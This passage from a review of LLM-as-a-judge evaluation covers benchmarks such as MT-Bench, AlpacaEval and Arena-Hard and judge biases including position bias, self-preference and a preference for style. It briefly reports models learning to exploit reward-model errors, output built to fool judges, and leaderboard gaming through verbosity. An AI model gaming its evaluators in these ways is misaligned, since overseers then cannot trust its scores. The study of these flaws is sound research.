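Agreement also depended on the difference in win rate between the chatbots being compared. GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of comparisons without ties when the win rates were similar, and agreement rose to nearly 100% as the difference grew.

Some pairs were very uneven. LLaMA-13B had no training as an assistant. When a user asked for three examples of how bond purchases by the US central bank affect daily life, it listed "increasing the money supply" in all three. Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. Almost any reader would choose Vicuna's answer, and GPT-4 did too.

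The 85% is an average over easy and hard pairs, so a different selection of chatbots would have produced a different number. For example, the average would be 85% if the agreement rate were 98% on half the comparisons and 72% on the other half. A developer choosing between two versions of the same product should expect agreement nearer to 70%, when guessing would give 50%.

On LMSYS's June 2023 leaderboard, GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-v1 almost the same, while people mildly preferred Claude-v1. The MT-Bench column used single-answer grading, in which GPT-4 scored each of a chatbot's 160 answers from 1 to 10 and LMSYS took the average. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 7.94 and Claude-v1 7.90. Votes by Chatbot Arena visitors gave Claude-v1 an Elo rating of 1178 and GPT-3.5-turbo 1130. Elo is a system from chess that converts wins and losses into ratings, and a 48-point lead means an expected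 win rate of about 57%. The comparison is imperfect because MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena used different questions.

Over the whole leaderboard, the two measures mostly agreed. GPT-4 was clearly first on both, and LLaMA-13B was last on both.

### The paper's tests for bias

Zheng and colleagues also looked for systematic errors by the judges, errors that later researchers studied with much more data. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice. They then showed each judge the two answers in both orders.

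| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever answer came first | Favoured whichever answer came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining replies did not follow the required format. The test was deliberately hard because it compared two answers from the same chatbot, which are often about equally good. The problem nearly disappeared when the chatbots differed more. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, compared with 67.5% for GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

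Some of Claude-v1's bias came from the label "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but it made each verdict four times as expensive and left agreement with people about the same.

When the order of two answers was swapped, GPT-4's explanation could change along with its verdict. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It called whichever answer came first more detailed, praising one for its advice on dress and language and the other for its advice on eye contact and communication. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to doubt it.

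The test for verbosity bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. The researchers had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded items above the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%). The difference between the judges is large, but 23 answers give only a rough estimate of GPT-4's error rate. The test also covered only one crude kind of padding.

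The judges had more trouble with mathematics, including problems they could solve. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The total is $280, and GPT-4 got it right when the researchers asked it directly. When it judged two chatbots' answers, $115 and $295, it worked out the three subtotals correctly but added them up to $295 and declared the second chatbot correct.

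To measure this problem, the researchers had GPT-4 compare answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions. It judged each pair in both orders, making 20 judgments. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Failures |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem before judging | 6 of 20 |
| Compare with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

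Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem first did not always help, because it could still copy a mistake from the chatbots' answers. In the last method, GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate prompt without those answers, and its solution then served as the reference. This prevents GPT-4 from copying the chatbots' mistakes into its solution, but the reference is still wrong if GPT-4 solves the problem incorrectly.

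Zheng and colleagues said they had too little data to determine whether the judges preferred their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. However, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other chatbots. A controlled test would need the same answer in different chatbots' styles, and they saw no easy way to change the style without changing the quality.

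### When GPT-4 and a voter disagreed

When people chose a different answer from GPT-4 during the MT-Bench voting, the website showed them GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. They could keep their vote, change it or call GPT-4's judgment wrong. People found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, so in about 41% they found it reasonable but kept their vote.

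Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better, and sometimes it probably did. In one example, a user asked for headlines about bio-energy that handled its ethical problems carefully. GPT-4 detected that one chatbot's answer did not address the ethical part of the request, an omission a hurried reader could easily miss.

Other votes may have changed only because GPT-4 argued well. The experiment had no control group that read an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict, and the Japanese etiquette example shows that GPT-4 could write one. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 34% came from corrected mistakes and how much from persuasion.

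The result also makes it harder to treat the human votes as gold labels. If people are willing to change a third of their votes that disagreed with GPT-4 after reading a short paragraph, many of those votes were not firmly held.

### Preference, correctness and expertise

The study provides good evidence for the fairly narrow claim that GPT-4 usually preferred the same chatbot as graduate students and Arena visitors did when the chatbots differed clearly in quality. This agreement was useful in 2023, when new chatbots appeared every week and human votes were slow to collect.

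A vote for an answer did not necessarily mean that the answer was correct. Voters gave one overall verdict that combined accuracy with relevance, creativity and other qualities, which Zheng and colleagues listed as a limitation. They also acknowledged focusing on helpfulness and largely neglecting safety.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* also shows that a model can learn to answer in a style that GPT-4 rates highly while gaining little knowledge. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 high-quality conversations more than doubled its MT-Bench score, from 2.74 to 5.95, but raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, only from 35.2 to 37.3. Plain LLaMA-13B had a much higher MMLU score of 47.0, but scored only 2.61 on MT-Bench.

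Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer models as judges on both kinds of task, using 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons and JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, excluding pairs that people called ties. Their accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 65% to 96%.

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
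|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |

These two judges scored almost the same on MT-Bench, but GPT-4o made about seven times as many errors as the other on JudgeBench. An agreement rate of 80% or more on chat preferences is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer. The best judges of 2026 did no better than 85% on MT-Bench, which suggests that disagreement among the human voters now limits the score.

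Norman and colleagues also reported kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and attributed the gap between the kappas and the agreement percentages to chance agreement. Ties seem to be part of the explanation, because the percentages leave out human ties while the kappas appear to include them. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70.

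The 2023 study provides even less evidence about expert work. The paper calls its MT-Bench voters experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers, but it did not match them to questions in their own fields. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had clinical specialists and LLM judges compare the same pairs of medical answers. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on the best system but ranked the others differently. The average rank correlation with the specialists (Kendall's tau) was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which showed strong self-preference.

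### The figure without its conditions

The paper's abstract and LMSYS's blog post, the summaries that most people read, already gave the figure of over 80% without the rule about ties. The post does say that LLM judges can stand in for human preferences "if used carefully", and warns that they make mistakes in mathematics and reasoning.

Later papers repeated the claim without some of its qualifications. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, says that LLM judges achieve over 80% agreement with human evaluators and are therefore a scalable alternative to human assessment. It mentions that the original study examined biases, but not that the study excluded ties or that agreement fell to about 70% for closely matched chatbots.

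*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) made the stronger claim that GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus on Chatbot Arena more often than individual people did. The Arena data contain no such consensus, since each conversation has only one voter. The 2023 paper did compare both with the majority on MT-Bench, and individual people agreed with it more often than GPT-4 did. The rates were 90% for people and 85% for GPT-4 without ties, and 81% and 67% with ties. The mistake may come from the 2023 paper's comparison of 85% for GPT-4 with 81% for people, but those figures measure agreement with one randomly chosen person.

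## How LLM judges became a standard instrument, 2023 to 2024

In June 2023, less than three months after the Vicuna announcement, LMSYS reported that GPT-4 grading had become popular and that several other projects had adopted it. All 31 chatbots on LMSYS's leaderboard that month had an MT-Bench score from GPT-4, but 11 had no rating from human votes. A new chatbot could get a human rating only after enough visitors had voted, whereas GPT-4 could grade its answers straight away.

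Over the next year, researchers built benchmarks around LLM judges that anyone with a few dollars could run.

### AlpacaFarm and the win rate

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* to compare methods of training on human feedback without paying for new feedback each time. The group, based mainly at Stanford, prompted OpenAI's models to stand in for crowd workers, both to supply the votes used in training and to evaluate the finished models.

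AlpacaFarm combined 805 instructions from five public test sets for its evaluation. Each new model answered all of them, and the simulated workers compared its answers with those of a reference model, text-davinci-003. The model's win rate is the percentage of instructions on which they prefer its answer. Because the reference stays the same, a new model needs only 805 comparisons, however many other models are already on the list.

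Crowd workers cost $242 for each model evaluated. The simulated workers, a pool of 13 combinations of model and prompt, cost about $10 per model, or $12 per 1,000 comparisons. They matched the majority vote of three crowd workers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowd worker.

The rankings of training methods agreed much more closely than the individual verdicts. When Dubois and colleagues trained and tested the methods with simulated feedback, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback. Some results were still reversed. For example, people slightly preferred a small model trained on human votes to ChatGPT (win rates of 55% and 53%), while the simulated workers clearly favoured ChatGPT over a model trained the same way on simulated votes (61% and 47%). ChatGPT was told to keep its answers short in this test, which probably lost it votes.

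### AlpacaEval

The AlpacaFarm group then turned the evaluation into a public leaderboard called AlpacaEval, which replaced the 13 simulated workers with a single GPT-4 prompt. The project's documentation, *AlpacaEval* on PyPI, compares several evaluators on about 650 instructions with four human votes each.

| Evaluator | Agreement with the human majority | Price per 1,000 comparisons | Time per 1,000 comparisons |
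|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | $13.60 | 24 minutes |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | $0.40 | 3 minutes |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | $300 | 10 hours |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 62.2% | $0 | none |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | $0.80 | 5 minutes |

GPT-4 was about 22 times cheaper than crowd workers and 25 times faster. It also agreed with the majority slightly more often than a single worker did, although a judge can achieve that simply by being more consistent than individual people.

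When AlpacaEval measured how well judges matched crowd workers' preferences, a rule that always picked the longer answer came within four points of a human worker and beat ChatGPT. AlpacaEval's maintainers suspected that this reflected their particular crowd workers more than what people really want. They also noticed that the workers often favoured style over factual accuracy.

The first version of the AlpacaEval leaderboard soon left top models little room to improve their scores. GPT-4 beat the reference model on 95.3% of instructions, and Claude beat it on 88.4%. AlpacaEval 2.0 used GPT-4 Turbo as both the new reference and the judge. It also recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each answer, so a narrow preference counted for less than a strong one. A run cost less than $10 and took less than three minutes. The PyPI page advises against using the results to decide whether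 to release a model, partly because the benchmark does not test for harm.

### Estimating the preference at equal length

Developers could raise their AlpacaEval scores by making their models write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the reference model's. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from several factors:

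P(judge prefers the model) = 1 / (1 + e^−(M + L + I))

- M is the model's general strength compared with the reference model.
- L is the effect of length. It equals a fitted coefficient times tanh(d), where d is the difference in length between the two answers divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so extra words matter less once an answer is already much longer.
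- I adjusts for the instruction, since a model may do relatively better on difficult instructions than on easy ones.

After fitting the regression to the judge's preferences, they set L to zero and recalculated the probability for each instruction. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these probabilities over all 805 instructions. Suppose M and I add up to −0.4 for some instruction, and a long answer makes L 0.6. The predicted preference is 55%, but it drops to 40% when L is set to zero, so at equal length the model would have been more likely to lose than win.

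After the correction, the reference model still scored exactly 50% against itself. But a developer could now cheat by shortening answers wherever a model did badly, so that the regression would attribute the poor results to length. Dubois and colleagues discouraged this by adding a small penalty for large length coefficients.

To test the method, they asked models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

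| Model and scoring | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from writing more, but Claude 2.1 still gained five points. Some of that gain may be deserved, because a more detailed answer can contain more useful information. The regression can't separate useful detail from padding in an individual answer.

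Length control raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test (which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data) gave a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The 38 models also covered a wide range, including some that are easy to tell apart. The Arena-Hard paper later measured a correlation of 0.92 on 20 leading models.

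### Arena-Hard and the separation of models

A high rank correlation does not guarantee that a benchmark can tell two similar models apart, which is what developers often need. Members of the Chatbot Arena team designed Arena-Hard with this in mind and introduced it in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). The full paper followed in June: Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, described how they used language models to choose the questions as well as grade the answers:

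1. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, longer conversations and prompts in other languages than English.
2. Software grouped the remaining prompts into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt scored one point for each.
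4. They discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. This removed greetings and most casual requests.
5. They chose 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each, which gave 500.

The selection cost about $500, while the paper puts the cost of GPQA, a set of about 500 expert-written multiple-choice questions, at more than $120,000. GPT-4 Turbo's quality labels agreed with a majority vote of three other language models 85.6% of the time, but that check involved no human labels.

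GPT-4 Turbo grades a model by comparing the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference between the two answers on a five-point scale. It repeats each comparison with the answers in the opposite order. Grading one model takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20.

Li and colleagues measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2%, and MT-Bench only 22.6%. MT-Bench had 80 questions and its scores often bunched near the top, so it could not distinguish most of the leading models.

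Separability measures how clearly a benchmark distinguishes between models, but a judge with a consistent bias can separate two models confidently and in the wrong order. Li and colleagues therefore also compared their ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The Spearman correlation was 93.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama 3 70B, so changing the judge could change the ranking considerably even when the questions and answers stayed the same.

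The abstract gives a higher figure, a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings. For that comparison, the researchers used only Chatbot Arena's harder English prompts and statistically removed the effects of length and formatting from both the judge's verdicts and the human votes. The figure is good evidence that the two rankings agree after adjusting for style, but it does not measure how closely the ordinary Arena-Hard score follows ordinary votes.

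### Open judge models

A benchmark that uses GPT-4 as its judge depends on OpenAI, which can change or withdraw the model and make old scores hard to reproduce. Everyone who uses the benchmark also has to send their data to OpenAI. Several groups responded by training judges that researchers could download and run themselves.

In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 300,000 verdicts from GPT-3.5, after discarding verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. They tested the model on about 1,000 comparisons labelled by three trained annotators, leaving out cases where the annotators strongly disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter version matched the human labels 59.3% of the time and the 70-billion version 66.9%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4 and about 33% for guessing.

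PandaLM was also cheap enough to guide training decisions. Wang and colleagues used the small version to choose among 80 combinations of training settings for each of five models. Human experts then compared each resulting model with a version trained on standard settings, using 170 instructions. On average, they preferred the model trained on the chosen settings on 80 instructions and the standard one on 25. The judge was wrong on two comparisons in five, but it still helped find better settings because many of its errors cancelled out over a large number of comparisons.

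Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) paid about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgments and used them to train *JudgeLM*, a set of judges with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The smallest could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight data-centre GPUs if it did not write explanations. Zhu, Wang and Wang report more than 90% agreement with GPT-4, whose verdicts JudgeLM was trained to imitate. They say in the abstract that this surpasses agreement between humans, but the human figure comes from MT-Bench, a different test. The largest JudgeLM scored 75.2% on PandaLM's human labels, higher than GPT-4.

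Both projects made judging reproducible, since a downloaded model does not change, but their judges learned from OpenAI's models and could inherit those models' preferences. Their verdicts were also fairly general. *Prometheus* (2023) introduced an open judge trained on thousands of different rubrics, so that users could supply their own criteria. Its scores correlated with human scores about as well as GPT-4's did, and 58.6% of the time evaluators preferred its written feedback to GPT-4's. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to pairwise comparison in *Prometheus 2*. They reported that, of the open judges they tested on eight benchmarks, theirs matched human and GPT-4 judgments most closely.

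### Judges in safety benchmarks

Safety researchers needed judges to decide whether a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) had actually produced a harmful reply. Some early tests searched replies for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every reply without one as a successful attack, even if it was rambling or useless.

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in February 2024, uses a fine-tuned Llama 2 model to decide whether a reply carries out the harmful request. Requests for copyrighted text are an exception, because a program can compare the reply with the original.

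StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, came out the same month. Its judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. A refusal scores zero, and a vague reply scores little more. Under this stricter grading, many jailbreaks that earlier tests had rated highly effective did poorly. Some persuaded a model to answer but made its answers worse. A lenient judge would have exaggerated the danger from these attacks, although overly strict grading can also lead evaluators to overlook a real danger.

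### Verdicts as a training signal

Constitutional AI had already used a model's verdicts to train an assistant to be less harmful. Dubois and colleagues tested the idea for general helpfulness in AlpacaFarm. They trained reward models on votes from different sources, used those reward models for reinforcement learning, and asked crowd workers to compare the resulting models' outputs with those of text-davinci-003.

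| Training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Human votes | 55% |
| Votes from a single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| No votes, only example answers | 44% |
| Votes from 13 simulated workers, with added noise | 43% |

GPT-4's votes produced about half the improvement that human votes did, at a small fraction of the cost. The noisy votes produced no improvement. Dubois and colleagues had deliberately reversed a quarter of them to imitate human inconsistency, because they cared more about simulating human feedback realistically than about training a better model.

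The noise made the simulation more useful for studying one common failure. When researchers trained a model for longer on human votes, its win rate rose and then fell as it learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The noisy simulation reproduced this decline, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not, even though it agreed with people more often. A researcher relying on that prompt might have trained for too long.

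Training on either kind of vote also made answers longer. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the gain in win rate may therefore have come from the same preference for longer answers that affected AlpacaEval.

### Money, raters and reviewers

Cheap judges mattered most to groups that could not afford human evaluation. At AlpacaFarm's price of $0.30 per comparison, paying crowd workers to check 170 answers from each of PandaLM's 80 combinations would have cost about $4,000 per model. A university group could run its own judge and pay only for computing time, or use AlpacaEval for less than $10.

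Human evaluation appeared in a smaller share of EMNLP papers on long-form text in 2025 than in 2023, but Mei and colleagues' counts imply that the number of these papers using it rose from about 195 to about 374. The counts don't measure what companies spent on annotation.

Some paid raters began checking the LLM judge instead of rating every new model. AlpacaEval's maintainers collected 20,000 human votes and reused them to test one evaluator after another. Chatbot Arena collected more than a million votes from unpaid visitors.

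Reviewers' attitudes are harder to document, but the papers they accepted give some indication. Among leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS published *AlpacaFarm* in 2023 and ICLR accepted *Prometheus* for 2024. Papers on new training methods soon used LLM-judged benchmarks as a routine measure of success. *RainbowPO* (2024), for example, evaluated its method on AlpacaEval with the default judging template and described the benchmark as validated against 20,000 human annotations. That validation used older models and the instructions from the benchmark's first version. AlpacaEval's PyPI page recommends that users check the judge against their own instructions and human labels.

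### How leaderboards shaped the models

AlpacaEval's leaderboard accepted results that developers had produced themselves, and its maintainers only had time to rerun the top five models. High scores brought attention, and developers could easily raise their scores by making their models' answers longer.

The length correction gives some evidence that some developers exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. Dubois and colleagues found that it moved a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, up 20 places on the leaderboard. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. This does not prove that developers intended to exploit the bias, because training on human votes also encourages long answers.

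Formatting and detail could raise scores on Arena-Hard too. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they corrected for length and formatting, the same instruction lowered its score slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8.

Leaderboards based on human votes had similar problems. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena that it had customised to appeal to voters and that differed from the public release. The site's operators changed their rules afterwards (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Other leaderboards used statistical corrections from the start. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on users' votes that adjusts for response length, formatting and loading time.

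### What was still in use by 2026

AlpacaEval is no longer under active development, and its code last changed in December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. MT-Bench is too easy for ranking current chatbots, but its human votes are still useful for testing LLM judges, as in Norman and colleagues' 2026 study of 21 models.

Arena-Hard lasted longer because its developers replaced the questions. Version 2.0 has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to *arena-hard-auto*, SourcePulse's summary of the project. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, listed scores for both versions in 2026. Scores from the two versions are not comparable because both the questions and the judges changed.

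Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, was still adding new models to its text leaderboard in October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It had also expanded from chat to search, coding and agents. Arena replaced the fixed rules on its agent leaderboard with an LLM judge because the rules had sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failed commands.

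## Systematic errors found in LLM judges, 2023 to 2026

Systematic errors in a judge's verdicts favour the same kind of answer every time, so they do not cancel out over a large test as random errors mostly do. A larger test only makes the wrong result look more certain. Zheng and colleagues looked for systematic errors with small samples, such as 80 questions for position bias and 23 answers for verbosity bias. Later studies used more data and newer judges, and some replaced human preferences with labels for objective correctness.

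### Position bias

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, repeated the Vicuna evaluation with the answers in both orders, using a prompt that told the judge to ignore the order. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of the 80 questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 questions (46.3%). ChatGPT was a less consistent judge and favoured the second answer, with Vicuna winning on 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second.

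As in the MT-Bench tests, the bias mattered much less when one chatbot was clearly better. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, it changed its verdict on only four of the 80 questions.

Wang and colleagues tried several remedies, each added to the ones before:

1. The judge explains its reasoning before it gives scores. The original prompt asked for the scores first, and a model writes its text in order, so the explanation could not influence them.
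2. The judge runs three times, and the researchers average the scores.
3. The judge runs three more times with the answers swapped.
4. People decide the 20% of cases on which the six runs disagree most.

To find those cases, they calculated the entropy of the six verdicts, −Σ p × log p, where p is the share of runs that ended in each outcome (win, tie or loss). The entropy is 0 when all six verdicts are the same and 0.69 when three are wins and three are losses.

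| Evaluator | Agreement with the majority of three people | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, scores first | 52.7% | $2.00 |
| GPT-4, explanation first | 56.5% | $2.00 |
| Three runs | 58.7% | $3.19 |
| Six runs, half of them swapped | 62.5% | $6.38 |
| Six runs, with people deciding 20% of cases | 73.8% | $23.10 |
| One person, on average | 71.7% | $30.00 |

Six runs without swapping reached 60.9%, so swapping added only 1.6 points, or about one question out of 80. Part of the large gain from human help is built in, because the human labels for the hardest cases appear to be the same majority votes that defined the correct answers.

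Newer judges still have position bias, though its size varies between models. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a small test from 2026, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. In *With a Grain of SALT* (2024), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was fairly consistent, with a kappa of 0.70 to 0.80 between its verdicts when the answers were shown in different orders.

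LLM judges can also be less consistent in some languages than in others. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) paired good answers with damaged copies, made for example by removing sentences or changing numbers, so that the original was always better. When the order of the two answers was swapped, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the same verdict 63% of the time in English and 48% in Swahili. These estimates are rough because the study used only ten original answers per language.

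Judging each pair in both orders remains the usual remedy for position bias. It stops the bias from favouring one system, but it doesn't show which answer is better when the judge chose by position alone. If a judge always chooses the first answer, averaging its two verdicts gives a tie, however different the answers are.

### Self-preference and self-recognition

A judge may favour its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found a way to separate these explanations without human ratings. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then had each model compare its own summaries with those of the others.

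Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average preference of 0.7 over GPT-3.5's. If they really are that much better, GPT-3.5 should give its own summaries about 0.3. If it gives them 0.5, the two add up to 1.2, so the judges can't both be neutral. The sum was above 1 for every pair of models in the study.

The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time when shown it beside one by a person or another model, compared with 50% for guessing. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more than 90% accurate. A model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with how well it recognised them.

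Panickssery and colleagues looked for signs that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. When they swapped the source labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred those falsely labelled as their own. This happened on only one of the two sets of articles, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect. The researchers said that the correlation between recognition and preference did not prove their explanation. A model might favour its own text because the wording is familiar, without identifying the author.

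In either case, removing the author's name from an answer is not enough to prevent self-preference, because the style remains. Developers can instead use a judge from a different model family. GPT-5.5's verdicts in the 2026 comparison of medical answers showed that self-preference persists in newer models.

### Style over substance

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges on Arena-Hard for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria. Across four judges, the average correlation between models' overall scores and their scores on each criterion was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

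These correlations do not show that style determined the verdicts, because the same judge supplied both sets of scores, and a good overall impression could have raised its rating for style. In a second, more direct experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered all of one model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini grade them again.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| More repetitive wording | 8% |
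| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in a sarcastic tone | 96% |

A sarcastic tone lowered the model's score about seven times as much as a factual error in every answer did. The judge may have missed some of the errors, since the rest of each answer was unchanged, but they would still have misled a user who relied on those answers.

Human voters share some of LLM judges' preferences. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard's LLM-judged scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. For Chatbot Arena's human votes, the correlations were higher but still only 0.68 and 0.65. Even a judge trained to predict such votes perfectly would reward style. LLM judges have also given high scores to output designed to exploit them.

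Length control corrects for one feature of style. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tried to correct for many features at once. They had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then fitted a logistic regression for each judge:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Each d records which answer the judge rated higher on one quality, and each w is that quality's weight in the judge's overall choice. The constant b measures any general lean towards A or B.

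Judges often agreed on which response had more of a given quality but disagreed about how much that quality mattered. Cao and colleagues excluded two judges with severe position bias. When two of the remaining 19 chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the qualities. In one comparison of home-workout plans, all 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insightfulness found the other more insightful, but they split 11 to 8 on which was better. Some judges' priorities were also questionable. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

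The researchers then kept each judge's ratings of the qualities but fitted new weights to the datasets' own labels. Average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges they compared, but with all the training data, fine-tuning was better for three of them.

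New weights help only if the original ratings are sound. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy 64.2% of the time. In the remaining cases, at least one judge must have been wrong about the facts.

### Too few ties

Ties were the weak point in the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 with people, and *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with GPT-4.1. The study used 5,103 votes from Search Arena, where visitors compare chatbots that search the web. Visitors called 20.5% of the comparisons a tie and said both answers were bad in another 11.4%, while GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25%.

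In the published counts, people chose a winner in 3,475 comparisons. GPT-4.1 chose the same winner in 2,298 of these and the opposite one in 1,102, which leaves about 75 ties. It declared about 217 ties in total, so only about 140 can have matched the roughly 1,630 cases in which people saw no winner, or fewer than one in ten. The prompt may have contributed to this, because its standard for a tie, that two answers cite the same sources and give nearly identical information, was narrower than most visitors would use.

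Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 list the facts that a good answer should contain and check which of them each answer covered. If the two answers' scores were within 0.07 of each other, the comparison counted as a tie. Compared with the ordinary judge, this reduced the number of opposite verdicts from 1,102 to 817, but also the number of correct winners from 2,298 to 1,862. When the methods chose a winner in these comparisons, the fact count was wrong in 30% of cases and the ordinary judge in 32%, so most of the improvement came from choosing a winner less often.

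### JudgeBench: correct answers as gold labels

Style can mislead people as well as LLM judges, so human preferences can't show whether it has misled a judge. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore built *JudgeBench* from pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, checked its answers against the known solutions, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. For each of these, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because both answers came from the same model, the judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

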